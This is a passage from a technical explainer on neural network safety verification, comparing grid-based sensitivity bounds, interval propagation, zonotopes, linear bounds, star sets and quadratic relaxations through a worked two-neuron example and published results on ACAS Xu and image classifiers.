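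Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, describe a method that handles all of these functions. They released it in August 2017, four months before the exact method. It starts from ordinary test runs and adds a bound on how much the output can change between them:

1. Cover the input set with grid cells. A cell of radius δ is a cube that contains every input whose coordinates each differ from the cell's centre by at most δ.
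2. Run the network at the centre of each cell.
3. Calculate how far the output can move from that result while the input stays in the cell.
4. Draw a cube of that radius around each output, and take the union of the cubes.

Every input in the set lies in some cell, so its output lies in that cell's cube. The union of these cubes therefore contains the whole reachable set.

Step 3 uses the network's maximum sensitivity, which is the largest change in the output when the input moves by at most δ from a chosen point. The size of a change is the largest change in any single coordinate. Earlier neural network research defined sensitivity as the average change, which is useful for choosing weights or architectures but can't support a proof of safety because some changes are larger than the average.

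### The bound for one layer

Suppose a neuron has weights w_1, …, w_n, bias θ and activation function f. At the centre of the cell it receives

β = w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n + θ.

Each x_j can move by δ in either direction. To make the neuron's input as large as possible, raise every x_j that has a positive weight and lower every x_j that has a negative one. The opposite moves make it as small as possible. This gives

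β_max = β + δ(|w_1| + … + |w_n|), β_min = β − δ(|w_1| + … + |w_n|).

The paper states these as two linear programs, but the formulas give the answers without a solver. The neuron's output can then move by at most

γ = max( |f(β_max) − f(β)|, |f(β_min) − f(β)| ).

The program computes γ for every neuron in the layer. The largest of these values becomes the radius for the next layer, and the layer's output at the current centre becomes the next centre. Repeating this up to the last layer gives the radius of the output cube.

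The result is exactly the maximum sensitivity for a single layer but only an upper bound for several layers, although Xiang and colleagues call it "maximum sensitivity" in both cases. The cube passed to the next layer usually contains combinations of hidden values that no input in the cell produces. Including them can only make the output cube larger, so the guarantee still holds.

### Why the activation function must be monotonic

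The formula for γ evaluates f only at the two ends of the neuron's input range. This is enough if f never decreases, because any β between β_min and β_max then gives an f(β) between f(β_min) and f(β_max). The proof uses no other property of f, so it applies to ReLU, tanh and the logistic function.

Even a discontinuous function can meet the condition, such as a step function that jumps from 0 to 1. However, if a neuron's input crosses the jump within a cell, the neuron's γ is 1 no matter how small the cell is.

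The bound can fail for a function that rises and falls, such as the bell curve f(z) = e^(−z²). Suppose a neuron's input is 1 at the centre and can range from −1 to 3. f is about 0.37 at both the centre and −1, and almost zero at 3, so the formula gives γ ≈ 0.37. But f reaches 1 at z = 0, a change of 0.63 from the centre, so the cube would be too small and a SAFE verdict could be wrong.

*Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Johnson, 2018) extends the approach to the bell curve by using 1 as the upper bound whenever the input range contains zero. The same idea works for any function whose highest and lowest values on an interval are easy to find.

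### The example network with 1 to 400 cells

With a single cell, δ = 1 and the centre is (0, 0). At the centre, z = (0, −1), so the hidden vector and the output are both (0, 0). Each hidden neuron has two weights of size 1, so its input can move by up to 2 in either direction. The first neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2, so its output can rise by up to 2. The second neuron's input ranges from −3 to 1, so its output can rise by up to 1. The larger rise, 2, is the radius for the output layer. Each output neuron has two weights of size 1, so each output can move by up to 4. The cube is therefore the square −4 ≤ y1 ≤ 4, −4 ≤ y2 ≤ 4, while the true range of y1 is 0 to 2.

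Smaller cells give tighter bounds. Each of the two layers at most doubles the radius, so every output cube has a half-width of at most 4δ. The cell in the corner near (1, 1) produces the highest cube. For δ ≤ 0.5, its centre is (1 − δ, 1 − δ), where the network outputs (2 − 2δ, 2 − 2δ). Adding 4δ gives y1 ≤ 2 + 2δ, which also holds for the single cell.

| Cells | Radius δ | Upper bound on y1 | Region A (y1 ≥ 1.5) | Region B (y1 ≥ 2.25) | Region C (small square) |
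|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | UNCERTAIN | UNCERTAIN | UNCERTAIN |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | UNCERTAIN | UNCERTAIN | UNCERTAIN |
| 16 | 0.25 | 2.5 | UNSAFE | UNCERTAIN | UNCERTAIN |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2.2 | UNSAFE | SAFE | UNCERTAIN |
| 400 | 0.05 | 2.1 | UNSAFE | SAFE | SAFE |

With 16 cells, one of the centres is (0.75, 0.75). Running the network on it gives (1.5, 1.5), which lies in region A, so the network can reach region A. With 100 cells, the bound of 2.2 excludes region B.

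Region C lies in the gap of the reachable set, 0.4 from the nearest output. Every cube is centred on a true output, so no cube with a half-width below 0.4 can reach region C. At δ = 0.05 the half-width is at most 0.2, which proves safety. At δ = 0.1 the half-width can be exactly 0.4, in which case the cube around (1, 1) runs from 0.6 to 1.4 in both coordinates and touches region C at the corner (1.4, 0.6).

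A finer grid isn't always better. With 81 cells (δ = 1/9), some cubes are wide enough to reach region C, but they happen to lie on either side of it, so this grid proves safety where the one with 100 cells fails.

### What the three verdicts mean

The verification algorithm first runs the network at every centre. If a centre in the input set gives an unsafe output, the algorithm returns UNSAFE. It checks that the centre is in the input set because, when that set isn't a box, cells at its edge can extend beyond it and have centres outside it. If no output is unsafe, the algorithm computes the cubes and returns SAFE if none of them intersects the unsafe region, or UNCERTAIN otherwise.

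The method is sound because both definite verdicts are correct. After an UNCERTAIN verdict, the user can choose a smaller δ and try again. If the activation functions are continuous and a gap separates the reachable set from the unsafe region, the method will prove safety once δ is small enough.

Without a gap, the algorithm may never determine whether the network is safe. If the example network must keep y1 at or below 2, it is safe, but the bound 2 + 2δ is above 2 for every δ. If y1 must instead stay strictly below 2, the network is unsafe, but only at the input (1, 1), which is a cell corner in every grid and never a centre. Both specifications stay UNCERTAIN however fine the grid is, so the method is not complete, whereas the exact method decides both.

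### The 2017 experiments

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on small tanh networks with two inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs without an activation function. For a network with random weights and inputs between 0 and 1, they measured how the computation time depends on the radius:

| Radius δ | Simulations (one per cell) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.044 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.053 |
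| 0.025 | 400 | 0.086 |
| 0.0125 | 1,600 | 0.251 |

The number of cells grew 64-fold but the run time grew less than 6-fold, probably because a fixed start-up time makes up most of the shorter runs. All 10,000 outputs from random inputs fell inside the set computed at δ = 0.1.

They then checked a specification on the same network. For first inputs from −1 to 2 and second inputs from 0.4 to 0.6, the first output had to stay between −3.7 and −1.5. The verdict was UNCERTAIN with δ = 0.1, which takes 15 cells, and SAFE with δ = 0.05, which takes 60.

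In the last experiment, a network predicts the position of the end of a two-joint robotic arm from its joint angles. Xiang and colleagues trained it on angles between 75° and 105°, where the arm normally works, but both angles can occasionally range from 60° to 120°. They asked whether the predicted position stays within a given rectangle over this wider range, where three quarters of the possible angle pairs lie outside the training range.

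At δ = 0.05 radians, the method returned UNCERTAIN, although none of 5,000 random simulations produced an unsafe output. At δ = 0.02, it returned SAFE. The proof covers the position the network predicts. It doesn't show that the prediction is accurate or that the arm itself stays in the rectangle.

### How the number of cells grows

If each of n inputs has a range of width r, the grid needs ⌈r/(2δ)⌉ cells along each input and ⌈r/(2δ)⌉ⁿ cells in total. The paper gives the count as ⌈1/(2δ)⌉ⁿ for a box in which every input lies between −1 and 1, but that formula is for a box of side 1. The stated box has side 2, so the correct count is ⌈1/δ⌉ⁿ, which is up to 2ⁿ times as large.

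| Inputs | Cells at δ = 0.1 | Cells at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the example network) | 100 | 400 |
| 5 (an ACAS Xu network) | 100,000 | 3,200,000 |
| 784 (an image of 28 by 28 pixels) | 10⁷⁸⁴ | about 10¹⁰²⁰ |

Halving the radius multiplies the number of cells by 4 for two inputs and by 32 for five. For the image, even splitting each pixel's range only in two gives about 10²³⁶ cells.

The method is feasible in principle for five inputs. The longest run in the timing table processed about 6,400 cells per second, and at that rate 3.2 million cells would take just over eight minutes. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons instead of 5, so each cell takes longer. It also has six hidden layers and an output layer, and each layer can enlarge the radius. The two layers of the example network multiply the radius by up to 4, so seven layers with weights of the same size could multiply it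 by 128. The output bounds from a grid with δ = 0.05 might then be too loose to be useful.

In return, the work per cell is roughly that of running the network a few times, even for a large network and whatever the activation patterns, whereas the exact method may have to split a set at every unstable neuron. The cells are also independent, so a program can process them in parallel. Liu and colleagues, who call the method MaxSens, describe it as suitable for networks with few inputs and outputs.

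### A separate interval for each neuron

Using a single radius for a whole layer discards information. In the single-cell calculation above, the first hidden neuron can output anything from 0 to 2 and the second anything from 0 to 1. The method replaces both ranges with −2 to 2, even though a ReLU neuron can't output a negative number, and so arrives at −4 ≤ y1 ≤ 4. Keeping separate lower and upper bounds for each neuron (interval propagation) gives 0 ≤ y1 ≤ 3 for the same cell.

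Xiang and Johnson made this change in May 2018. For each neuron, they multiply every positive weight by the upper bound of its input and every negative weight by the lower bound. Adding these products and the bias gives the highest value the neuron can receive. Swapping the upper and lower bounds gives the lowest. Applying the activation function to both values gives bounds on the neuron's output.

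In the example network, 4 cells are enough to exclude region B and 36 to exclude region C, while the single-radius method needs at least 81 for either.

The change would also have helped in the 2017 experiment that needed 60 cells. For the cell centred at (1.9, 0.5), the original method with δ = 0.1 gives a cube in which the first output reaches about −1.35, above the limit of −1.5. With the weights printed in the paper, separate intervals on the original 15 cells bound this output between about −3.53 and −1.66, so the specification holds without a finer grid.

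The tighter bounds seem to add little or no computation time. In an example with seven hidden tanh neurons, Xiang and Johnson report 0.062 seconds for 100 cells, 0.251 for 1,600 and 0.383 for 2,500. The time for 1,600 cells is the same as in the 2017 paper, although the 2017 network was slightly smaller.

Their printed formula mistakenly adds the bias once per input instead of once per neuron, which can make the result unsafe to use. In the example network, the computed range of z2 = x1 − x2 − 1 would be −4 to 0 instead of −3 to 1. The second neuron would appear to be always off, and the computed set would miss true outputs such as (1, −1).

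### Splitting only where the unsafe region is near

A uniform grid uses small cells everywhere, even where the output is far from the unsafe region. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, instead start with the whole input set as one box and compute an output interval for it. If the interval misses the unsafe region, the box is safe. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the box in half and tests both halves. It returns SAFE when no undecided boxes are left, and UNCERTAIN if an undecided box has become narrower than a chosen tolerance.

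For the example network and region B, the program computes 0 ≤ y1 ≤ 3 over the whole square, so it cuts the square at x1 = 0. In the left half, y1 is at most 1. The upper bound in the right half is still 3, so the program cuts that half at x2 = 0, leaving two boxes in which y1 is at most 2. The bounds on these three boxes prove that the network is safe.

The savings in the published experiments are large:

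| Network | Uniform grid | Guided by the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Random, five hidden layers of 10 neurons | 111,556 boxes, 294.37 seconds | 4,095 boxes, 21.45 seconds |
| Robotic arm | 729 boxes | 15 boxes, 0.27 seconds |

Some of this improvement comes from the tighter intervals, since the comparison used the 2017 method for the uniform grids. The running time also fell by less than the number of boxes did. On the random network, each box took about twice as long as a cell of the uniform grid.

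Xiang and colleagues also applied the algorithm to a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has 400 inputs (one for each pixel of a 20 by 20 image), 25 hidden neurons and ten outputs, all with logistic activation functions. They allowed only a 3 by 3 patch of pixels in the top left corner to change, by up to 0.5 per pixel. For an image of a 2, they proved in 512 bisections that no such change alters the network's classification. They proved the same for all 5,000 images in their data set. When they enlarged the patch to 4 by 4 pixels, they found a change that made the network classify the 2 as a 1.

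The proof for the smaller patch is feasible because only nine inputs vary. Halving each of the nine ranges once gives 2⁹ = 512 boxes, while halving all 400 would give about 10¹²⁰. Guided splitting can avoid many of these splits, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of inputs that matter. ReluVal reduces the number of splits further by estimating which input most influences the output and splitting that one first.

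The 2018 algorithm cannot return UNSAFE because it no longer runs the network on individual inputs. For region A, it would keep cutting boxes until they became too narrow and then return UNCERTAIN. Running the network at the centre of each undecided box would let the algorithm return UNSAFE again, with little extra computation.

### Using simulations to decide where to split

Simulations can also guide the splitting when there is no specification yet. In *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020) run the network on a sample of inputs and draw the smallest box around the resulting outputs. The true output range is at least as large as this box, so splitting an input box can't tighten the overall range if its output interval already lies inside the sampled box. The program therefore splits only the input boxes whose output intervals extend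 beyond the sampled box.

Every output interval comes from interval propagation, so the guarantee holds whatever the sample. A poor sample only causes more splitting. For the robotic arm, with 1,000 simulations and a tolerance of 0.01, the guided method used 397 boxes and took 0.1423 seconds, while a uniform partition used 16,384 boxes and took 4.4254 seconds. Both gave the same range, with x between −12.03 and 1.12 and y between 2.84 and 14.89. That range lies inside the safe rectangle, where x runs from −14 to 3 and y from 1 to 17.

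The method finds the outer limits of the reachable set but not gaps inside it. Suppose the sample for the example network includes the inputs (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), which produce the outputs (2, 2), (1, −1) and (0, 0). The sample's box is then 0 ≤ y1 ≤ 2, −1 ≤ y2 ≤ 2, which is the true range of the outputs. The program stops after the same two cuts as before. One of the three remaining output boxes is the square from 0 to 2 in both coordinates, which contains region C. More simulations wouldn't exclude region C, but splitting guided by the specification would continue until region C was excluded.

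The published pseudocode also has a gap that can make the computed set miss true outputs. It takes an input box off the list before testing it, and if the box is undecided but too narrow to split, it never adds the box's output interval to the result. Adding the interval before the program stops would restore the guarantee.

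## What is gained and lost by computing a larger, simpler set?

Exact methods can split a single input set into thousands of pieces, while an over-approximation method carries one set through the whole network. At an unstable neuron, where an exact method would cut the set in two, the over-approximation method uses a larger set that contains both parts. The final set can therefore include outputs the network cannot produce. If any of these fall in the unsafe region, the method may be unable to prove that a safe network is safe.

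The methods differ mainly in the shape they use to enclose the ReLU's graph. If an unstable neuron has output h and its input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the point (z, h) lies on a bent line that is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u).

### Boxes

The simplest shape is a rectangle, which allows any h between 0 and u whatever the value of z. Interval propagation uses this rule, and so does the "lazy" scheme that Tran and colleagues proposed in their 2019 paper alongside the exact stepReLU method. The lazy scheme finds the smallest box around the values of z in a layer, replaces every negative bound with zero, and passes the resulting box to the next layer. (The printed pseudocode has the test backwards and replaces the non-negative bounds.)

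In the example network, boxes give y1 a range of 0 to 3, as in the previous section, but its true maximum is 2. An output of 3 would need h1 = 2 and h2 = 1 at the same input, but h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 reaches 1 only at (1, −1).

Tran and colleagues also describe a mixed scheme, which starts with the exact method and switches to boxes when the number of pieces exceeds a limit the user chooses. It draws a box around each piece, groups boxes with similar bounds using a standard clustering algorithm, and merges each group into one larger box. The lazy scheme then handles the remaining layers. Tran and colleagues recommend setting the limit so that the switch happens only in the last layer or two, where the exact method is slowest.

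They compared the schemes on the three image networks mentioned earlier, in which seven pixels can change. The image shows the digit one, and the single output should stay close to 1. The table gives the computed output range and the time on one core:

| Network | Exact | Mixed | Boxes, input set divided first | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, 141 neurons | 0.910 to 0.956 (244 s) | 0 to 2.308 (163 s) | 0 to 6.527 (0.27 s) | 0 to 10.22 (0.005 s) |
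| 5 layers, 250 neurons | 0.990 to 0.993 (685 s) | 0.620 to 1.433 (73 s) | 0.345 to 2.079 (0.34 s) | 0 to 5.37 (0.006 s) |
| 2 layers, 1,000 neurons | timed out | timed out | 0.906 to 1.141 (9.6 s) | 0.779 to 1.258 (0.05 s) |

On the widest network, boxes gave a useful answer in 0.05 seconds, while the exact method didn't finish. On the two deeper networks, the boxes were too large to prove anything. For the second network, the mixed scheme took about a ninth of the exact method's time and produced a range narrow enough for Tran and colleagues to count it as a proof.

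### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a star set whose coefficients can each take any value from −1 to 1, with no further constraints. To find how far a coordinate can vary on either side of the center, a program adds up the absolute values of that coordinate's entries in the vectors, without solving any linear programs. A layer's weights and biases map a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. Neurons that depend on the same input share its coefficient, so the method tracks how they vary together.

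For an unstable neuron, the zonotope method encloses the bent line in a parallelogram with two vertical sides:

h = λz + μ + με, where λ = u/(u − l), μ = −ul/(2(u − l)), and ε is a new weight between −1 and 1.

In the example network, this gives h1 = z1/2 + 1/2 + ε1/2 and h2 = z2/4 + 3/8 + 3ε2/8. Adding them and substituting the inputs gives

y1 = 5/8 + (3/4)x1 + (1/4)x2 + (1/2)ε1 + (3/8)ε2.

All four weights range from −1 to 1, so y1 can differ from 0.625 by up to 1.875, which gives the range −1.25 to 2.5. The upper bound is better than the 3 from boxes because the zonotope records that h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs. The lower bound is worse because the parallelogram extends below zero, where no ReLU output can lie. A program can run both methods and keep the better bound on each side, which gives 0 to 2.5 here.

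### Symbolic linear bounds

Another approach bounds each neuron's output between two linear functions. For an unstable ReLU, the upper function is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which gives h ≤ λ(z − l). The lower bound is usually h ≥ 0 or h ≥ z. To bound a later neuron, the program substitutes these functions back through the layers until only the network's inputs remain, then evaluates the result over the input box.

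For y1 in the example network, the upper functions give

y1 ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/4 + 3/4) = (3/4)x1 + (1/4)x2 + 3/2,

which is at most 2.5. Using h ≥ 0 for both neurons gives a lower bound of 0.

Keeping only one lower function can lose information. Suppose the example network also had a neuron h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2), which is always on, and an output y3 = h1 − h3/2. This output equals |z1|/2 − 1, so its true minimum is −1. With either h1 ≥ 0 or h1 ≥ z1, the method finds only that y3 ≥ −2. The line z1/2 also lies below the ReLU, and using it gives the exact minimum. The tool α-CROWN searches for good slopes between 0 and 1 by numerical optimisation.

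### Approximate star sets

The smallest convex shape that contains the bent line is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Approximate star sets use this triangle relaxation. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* gives the rule in full. For each unstable neuron, the program adds one new weight α to the star, with three constraints:

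α ≥ 0, α ≥ z, α ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

It then sets the neuron's entries in the centre and the old basis vectors to zero and adds a new basis vector so that the neuron's output equals α. Stable neurons need no new weight, as in the exact method.

For the example network, the star starts with α1 = x1 and α2 = x2, and the two unstable neurons add α3 for h1 and α4 for h2. The new constraints are

α3 ≥ 0, α3 ≥ α1 + α2, α3 ≤ (α1 + α2)/2 + 1,

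α4 ≥ 0, α4 ≥ α1 − α2 − 1, α4 ≤ (α1 − α2)/4 + 1/2.

Maximising y1 = α3 + α4 with a linear program gives 2.5, at α1 = α2 = 1, α3 = 2 and α4 = 0.5. The minimum of y1 is 0.

For given values of l and u, the triangle lies inside the rectangle, the parallelogram and the shapes used for linear bounds, so a star is never looser than the sets these methods produce. Stars take more computation because finding l and u requires solving linear programs, which grow as the star gains weights. An ACAS Xu network can add up to 300 weights and 900 constraints to a star that starts with five weights. A relaxed star set saves time by solving these linear programs for only some neurons and using quick estimates of l and u for the rest. The estimated range always contains the true range, so the method stays sound, but the triangles can be larger.

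| Method | Shape for an unstable ReLU | Range of y1 | Range of y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | rectangle | 0 to 3 | −1 to 2 |
| Zonotope | parallelogram | −1.25 to 2.5 | −1.5 to 2.25 |
| Linear bounds (with h ≥ 0) | one line above, one below | 0 to 2.5 | −1 to 2 |
| Approximate star | triangle | 0 to 2.5 | −1 to 2 |
| Exact | the bent line itself | 0 to 2 | −1 to 2 |

The network is safe against region B (y1 ≥ 2.25), but none of the approximations can prove it.

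### The limits of convex relaxations

The triangle is the best convex shape for one neuron, but the bound of 2.5 is still too high because the star treats the neurons one at a time. At the input (1, 1), the second neuron has z2 = −1 and outputs 0. The triangle also allows h2 = 0.5 there, since −1 is the average of −3 and 1, and the outputs for those values, 0 and 1, average 0.5. But z2 takes the values −3 and 1 only at the inputs (−1, 1) and (1, −1), where h1 is 0. The triangle does not involve h1, so the star allows h2 = 0.5 together with h1 = 2.

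A relaxation that handles both neurons jointly could avoid this. The smallest convex set containing all the true combinations of x1, x2, h1 and h2 has a maximum y1 of exactly 2, because a linear function on such a set reaches its maximum at one of the original points. This bound would prove safety against region B.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that joint relaxations don't solve the problem in general. Researchers already knew that even the best one-neuron relaxation fails to give exact bounds for some ReLU networks, which is called the single-neuron convex barrier. The paper extends this result to relaxations of several neurons at once. In the example network, even the smallest convex set around the outputs contains the false output (1.5, 0.5), which any later layer would also have to process. The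 paper also proves that joint relaxations can become exact when a moderate number of specially designed ReLU neurons are added to the network, though this doesn't work for one-neuron relaxations.

Every convex set that contains the reachable set also meets region C, so even a more precise convex method can't show that the reachable set avoids C. To show this, the reachable set has to be split.

Tran and colleagues gave a similar example using ACAS Xu network 2-9 and the inputs of property 4. The output ranges from Sherlock, a tool that finds the lowest and highest value of each output, were narrow enough to prove the property. The team then chose an unsafe region in which "strong right" scores between 15.03 and 15.04 and "strong left" between 1.22 and 1.24. Both intervals lie inside Sherlock's ranges, so the tool can't exclude the region, but the exact set showed that the network's outputs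 never enter it for these inputs.

### How the error grows with depth

Each layer of an approximate method starts from a set that already contains values the network can't produce, and adds more. Extra layers can therefore make the bounds worse even if they don't change the network's function. Suppose we extend the example network with a ReLU layer that computes (y1 + y2)/2 and (y1 − y2)/2, which recovers h1 and h2, and then a layer without ReLU that recomputes y1 and y2. The true range of y1 stays 0 to 2 however often we repeat this.

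With boxes, the upper bound on y1 grows by half with each repetition, from 3 to 4.5 to 6.75, and reaches about 173 after ten. Every layer combines the extreme values of its inputs, although no single input to the network produces those extremes together. The zonotope allows negative values of h1 and h2, so the method treats the new neurons as unstable, and the upper bound rises from 2.5 to about 2.71 after one repetition. The star's upper bound stays at 2.5 because its constraints already keep h1 and h2 non-negative, so the new neurons are always on and need no triangles.

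The error of a star grows with depth in ordinary networks too. False values widen the range from l to u at later neurons, which enlarges their triangles and can make a stable neuron appear unstable.

### Splitting until every case is decided

Splitting the input set reduces the error, because a smaller set usually leaves fewer neurons unstable and gives narrower ranges for the others. If every part is safe, so is the whole set. Similarly, *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification (2020)* shows that the highest of the parts' upper bounds is a valid upper bound for the whole set. This holds because the input with the highest true output lies in one of the parts, and the relaxation for that part includes every output the network can produce there, so its bound can't be lower than this output.

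A program can split the input ranges, as in the guided bisection described in the previous section, or split an unstable neuron into its "on" and "off" cases. For the example network, splitting the second neuron is enough to exclude both B and C:

- If the second neuron is off, h2 = 0 and y1 = y2 = h1, which is at most 2. This excludes region B. It also excludes region C, where y1 is always larger than y2.
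- If the second neuron is on, the inputs lie in the triangle with corners (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, −1). There z1 ranges only from −1 to 1, so the triangle relaxation for the first neuron becomes h1 ≤ (z1 + 1)/2. The highest possible y1 falls to 1.5, which excludes region B. In this case y1 can exceed 1.4 only if y2 is negative, which excludes region C.

The program has to recompute the range of z1 after the split. If it kept the old range of −2 to 2, it could still exclude region B but not region C. The choice of neuron also matters. Splitting the first neuron instead leaves both regions undecided, because the upper bound on y1 is still 2.5 when that neuron is on.

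Splitting cannot prove the network safe for region A (y1 ≥ 1.5), because the network can reach that region. The linear program that maximises y1 over the star returns the input (1, 1), and running the network on it gives (2, 2), a real violation. The same input is a false alarm for region B, because the relaxation allowed an output of 2.5 there, while the network's actual output is 2. Verifiers therefore run the network on such candidates before splitting further.

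This procedure is branch and bound. The reachable-set method supplies the bounds, and the procedure splits only the cases they leave undecided. If it uses triangles and splits neurons, it is complete, at least with exact arithmetic, because once every neuron in a case is fixed as on or off, no triangles remain and the linear program is exact. N unstable neurons therefore need at most 2ᴺ cases. The exact method has the same worst case, but good bounds can decide most cases long before every neuron is fixed.

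Splitting the input set into boxes doesn't come with the same guarantee of finishing. The boundary x1 + x2 = 0 runs diagonally across the example network's input square, so some boxes will cross it no matter how small they are. According to Mao and colleagues, dividing the input set into suitable convex polytopes makes the bounds exact, and joint relaxations need fewer polytopes than one-neuron relaxations.

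### Results on ACAS Xu in 2020

The NNV experiments of Tran and colleagues compared several of these methods without any splitting. Properties 3 and 4 each hold on 42 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The table gives the number of networks each method proved safe and the total time for all 45:

| Method | Property 3 | Time (seconds) | Property 4 | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
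| Abstract domain (linear bounds) | 19 | 72 | 0 | 7 |
| Approximate stars | 29 | 52 | 32 | 19 |
| Exact stars | 42 | 1,371 | 42 | 470 |

(The paper's summary table gives 10 instead of 19 for the abstract domain, but its text and its results for individual networks give 19.)

For property 3, approximate stars verified about 70% of the safe networks as safe, in 1/26 of the time the exact method took. They returned UNKNOWN for the other 16 networks, of which 13 were safe and three were unsafe.

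The results for the abstract domain are harder to interpret. It proved property 3 on networks 1-1, 1-2 and 1-3 and approximate stars didn't, although the triangle that approximate stars use is never looser than the abstract domain's pair of linear bounds when both are computed from the same l and u. The two methods must have used different ranges for some neurons. The abstract domain also took about ten times as long on property 3 as on property 4, where it proved nothing, so perhaps it ran differently on the two properties.

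The input-splitting tool ReluVal decided all 45 networks for both properties. It was faster than exact stars on both, taking 416 seconds for property 3 and 27 seconds for property 4, because it split only where the bounds were too loose, whereas the exact method splits at every unstable neuron, even far from the unsafe region.

### Image networks and ImageStars

*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) adapts star sets to convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. An ImageStar consists of an anchor image plus weighted generator images, with linear constraints on the weights. For example, if an attacker can change only one pixel, the ImageStar needs only one generator image, which has a 1 at that pixel and zeros elsewhere.

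A convolution is an affine map, so the program applies the filters and biases to the anchor image, and only the filters to each generator image. The result is exact, as it is for ordinary stars. For ReLU layers, the program uses the triangle relaxation.

Max pooling, which replaces each small block of pixels with its largest value, needs its own relaxation. Suppose the two largest pixels in a block are 4 + α and 3, with α between −2 and 2. The first is larger when α > −1, and the second when α < −1, so the exact method would split the set at α = −1. The approximate method adds a new weight β for the maximum, with β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6.

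The main comparison used three networks that classify handwritten digits. For each of 100 correctly classified images, all pixels brighter than a threshold could turn almost black, independently of each other. On average this affected between 15 and 25 pixels. The table gives the percentage of images for which each method proved that the classification can't change, with about 25 pixels affected:

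| Network | Darkened pixels: highest value left | DeepPoly (linear bounds) | ImageStars | Time, DeepPoly (seconds) | Time, ImageStars (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.5% of the original | 65 | 71 | 54 | 119 |
| Medium | 1.5% of the original | 38 | 88 | 3,148 | 2,462 |
| Large | 0.5% of the original | 81 | 99 | 1,872 | 123 |

Zonotopes verified no images on any of the networks. On one image they took 93 seconds, compared with 0.74 for ImageStars, because they introduced so many new weights. On the large network, DeepPoly ran out of memory when the pixels could vary by up to 1.5%, while ImageStars verified 99% of the images. However, Tran and colleagues reimplemented the competing methods in NNV, so the times may be a poor guide to the speed of the original programs.

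They also analysed VGG16 and VGG19, two image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters each. For each of 20 photographs of bell peppers, they computed an adversarial version, a slightly altered image that the network misclassifies. The input set was a segment of the straight line between the two images. It started, for instance, 98% of the way to the adversarial image and covered at most 0.00002% of the line. A pixel that the attack changes by 10 brightness levels therefore varies by at most 0.000002 levels within this set. Using ImageStars, they proved the classification for 85% of the photographs with VGG16 and at least 95% with VGG19.

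The exact method also worked on these networks, because such a short line segment can break into relatively few pieces. For one photograph, it showed that VGG19 is not robust 98% of the way to the adversarial image and produced a picture that the network classifies as a strawberry. The approximate method returned UNKNOWN. Tran and colleagues conclude that the size of the input set is the most important factor, and that all methods, including theirs, handle large networks only when the input set is small.

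### Quadratic constraints

More recent work looks for tighter sets that aren't limited to linear constraints. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe each activation function by quadratic inequalities. For a ReLU, three conditions are enough:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(z − h) ≥ 0.

The first two constraints imply that h(z − h) can't be positive, so the third forces it to be zero. Then h is either 0 or z, which gives exactly the bent line rather than a triangle around it.

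The output bounds are still approximate, because the method cannot prove every valid bound. To prove one, it searches for non-negative multipliers such that the weighted sum of all the inequalities implies the bound, but some valid bounds have no such multipliers. The search is a semidefinite program, which is harder to solve than a linear program and requires a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues.

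Khalife and colleagues tighten the result for ReLU networks in two ways. They add constraints that link the neurons in blocks of up to 10, and they replace the boxes for the hidden layers with polytopes, which give narrower ranges for individual neurons. On the ACAS Xu networks, the polytopes narrowed these ranges by 39% on average in the fifth hidden layer and 62% in the sixth, compared with boxes. The following table gives the average width of the computed range for the "clear of conflict" score over the inputs of property 1:

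| Method | Average width | Approximate time per network |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, linked neurons and polytopes | 93 | 43 minutes, plus the time for the polytopes |
| Quadratic, linked neurons | 128 | 40 minutes |
| Quadratic, separate neurons | 182 | 83 seconds |
| Approximate stars (NNV) | 332 | 5.9 seconds |
| Linear bounds (α-CROWN) | 373 | 3.1 seconds |
| Zonotopes (CORA) | 5,242 | 0.16 seconds |

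(The times for the quadratic methods multiply the reported solver time per bound by ten, for a lower and an upper bound on each of five outputs.)

The best quadratic method gave a range less than a third as wide as the stars did, but it took 43 minutes, over 400 times as long. In that time, a branch-and-bound verifier could examine hundreds of smaller cases with α-CROWN, so computing a tighter single set isn't necessarily the better use of time. A verifier can also combine the two approaches by passing the narrower neuron ranges to α-CROWN, which reduced the width of its output ranges by about 33%. It only has to compute the neuron ranges once, since ranges that hold for the whole input set hold for every part of it.

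No finite list of quadratic inequalities exactly describes the curve of a smooth function such as tanh. Khalife and colleagues fit candidate inequalities to sampled points on and off the curve, then keep only those they can prove algebraically to hold over the whole range. As with the grid cells in the previous section, sampling only guides the method, and the proof provides the guarantee. They tested the method on random tanh networks of 27 shapes, with 32 to 384 hidden neurons. Depending on the shape, NNV's ranges were on average 36% to 104% wider than theirs. α-CROWN's ranges were up to 25% narrower than theirs on some narrow networks and up to 27% wider on the widest ones. On the largest networks, the quadratic method took 378 seconds and α-CROWN took 22, but α-CROWN ran on a graphics processor.

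## When is the whole output set needed, not just a safe or unsafe verdict?

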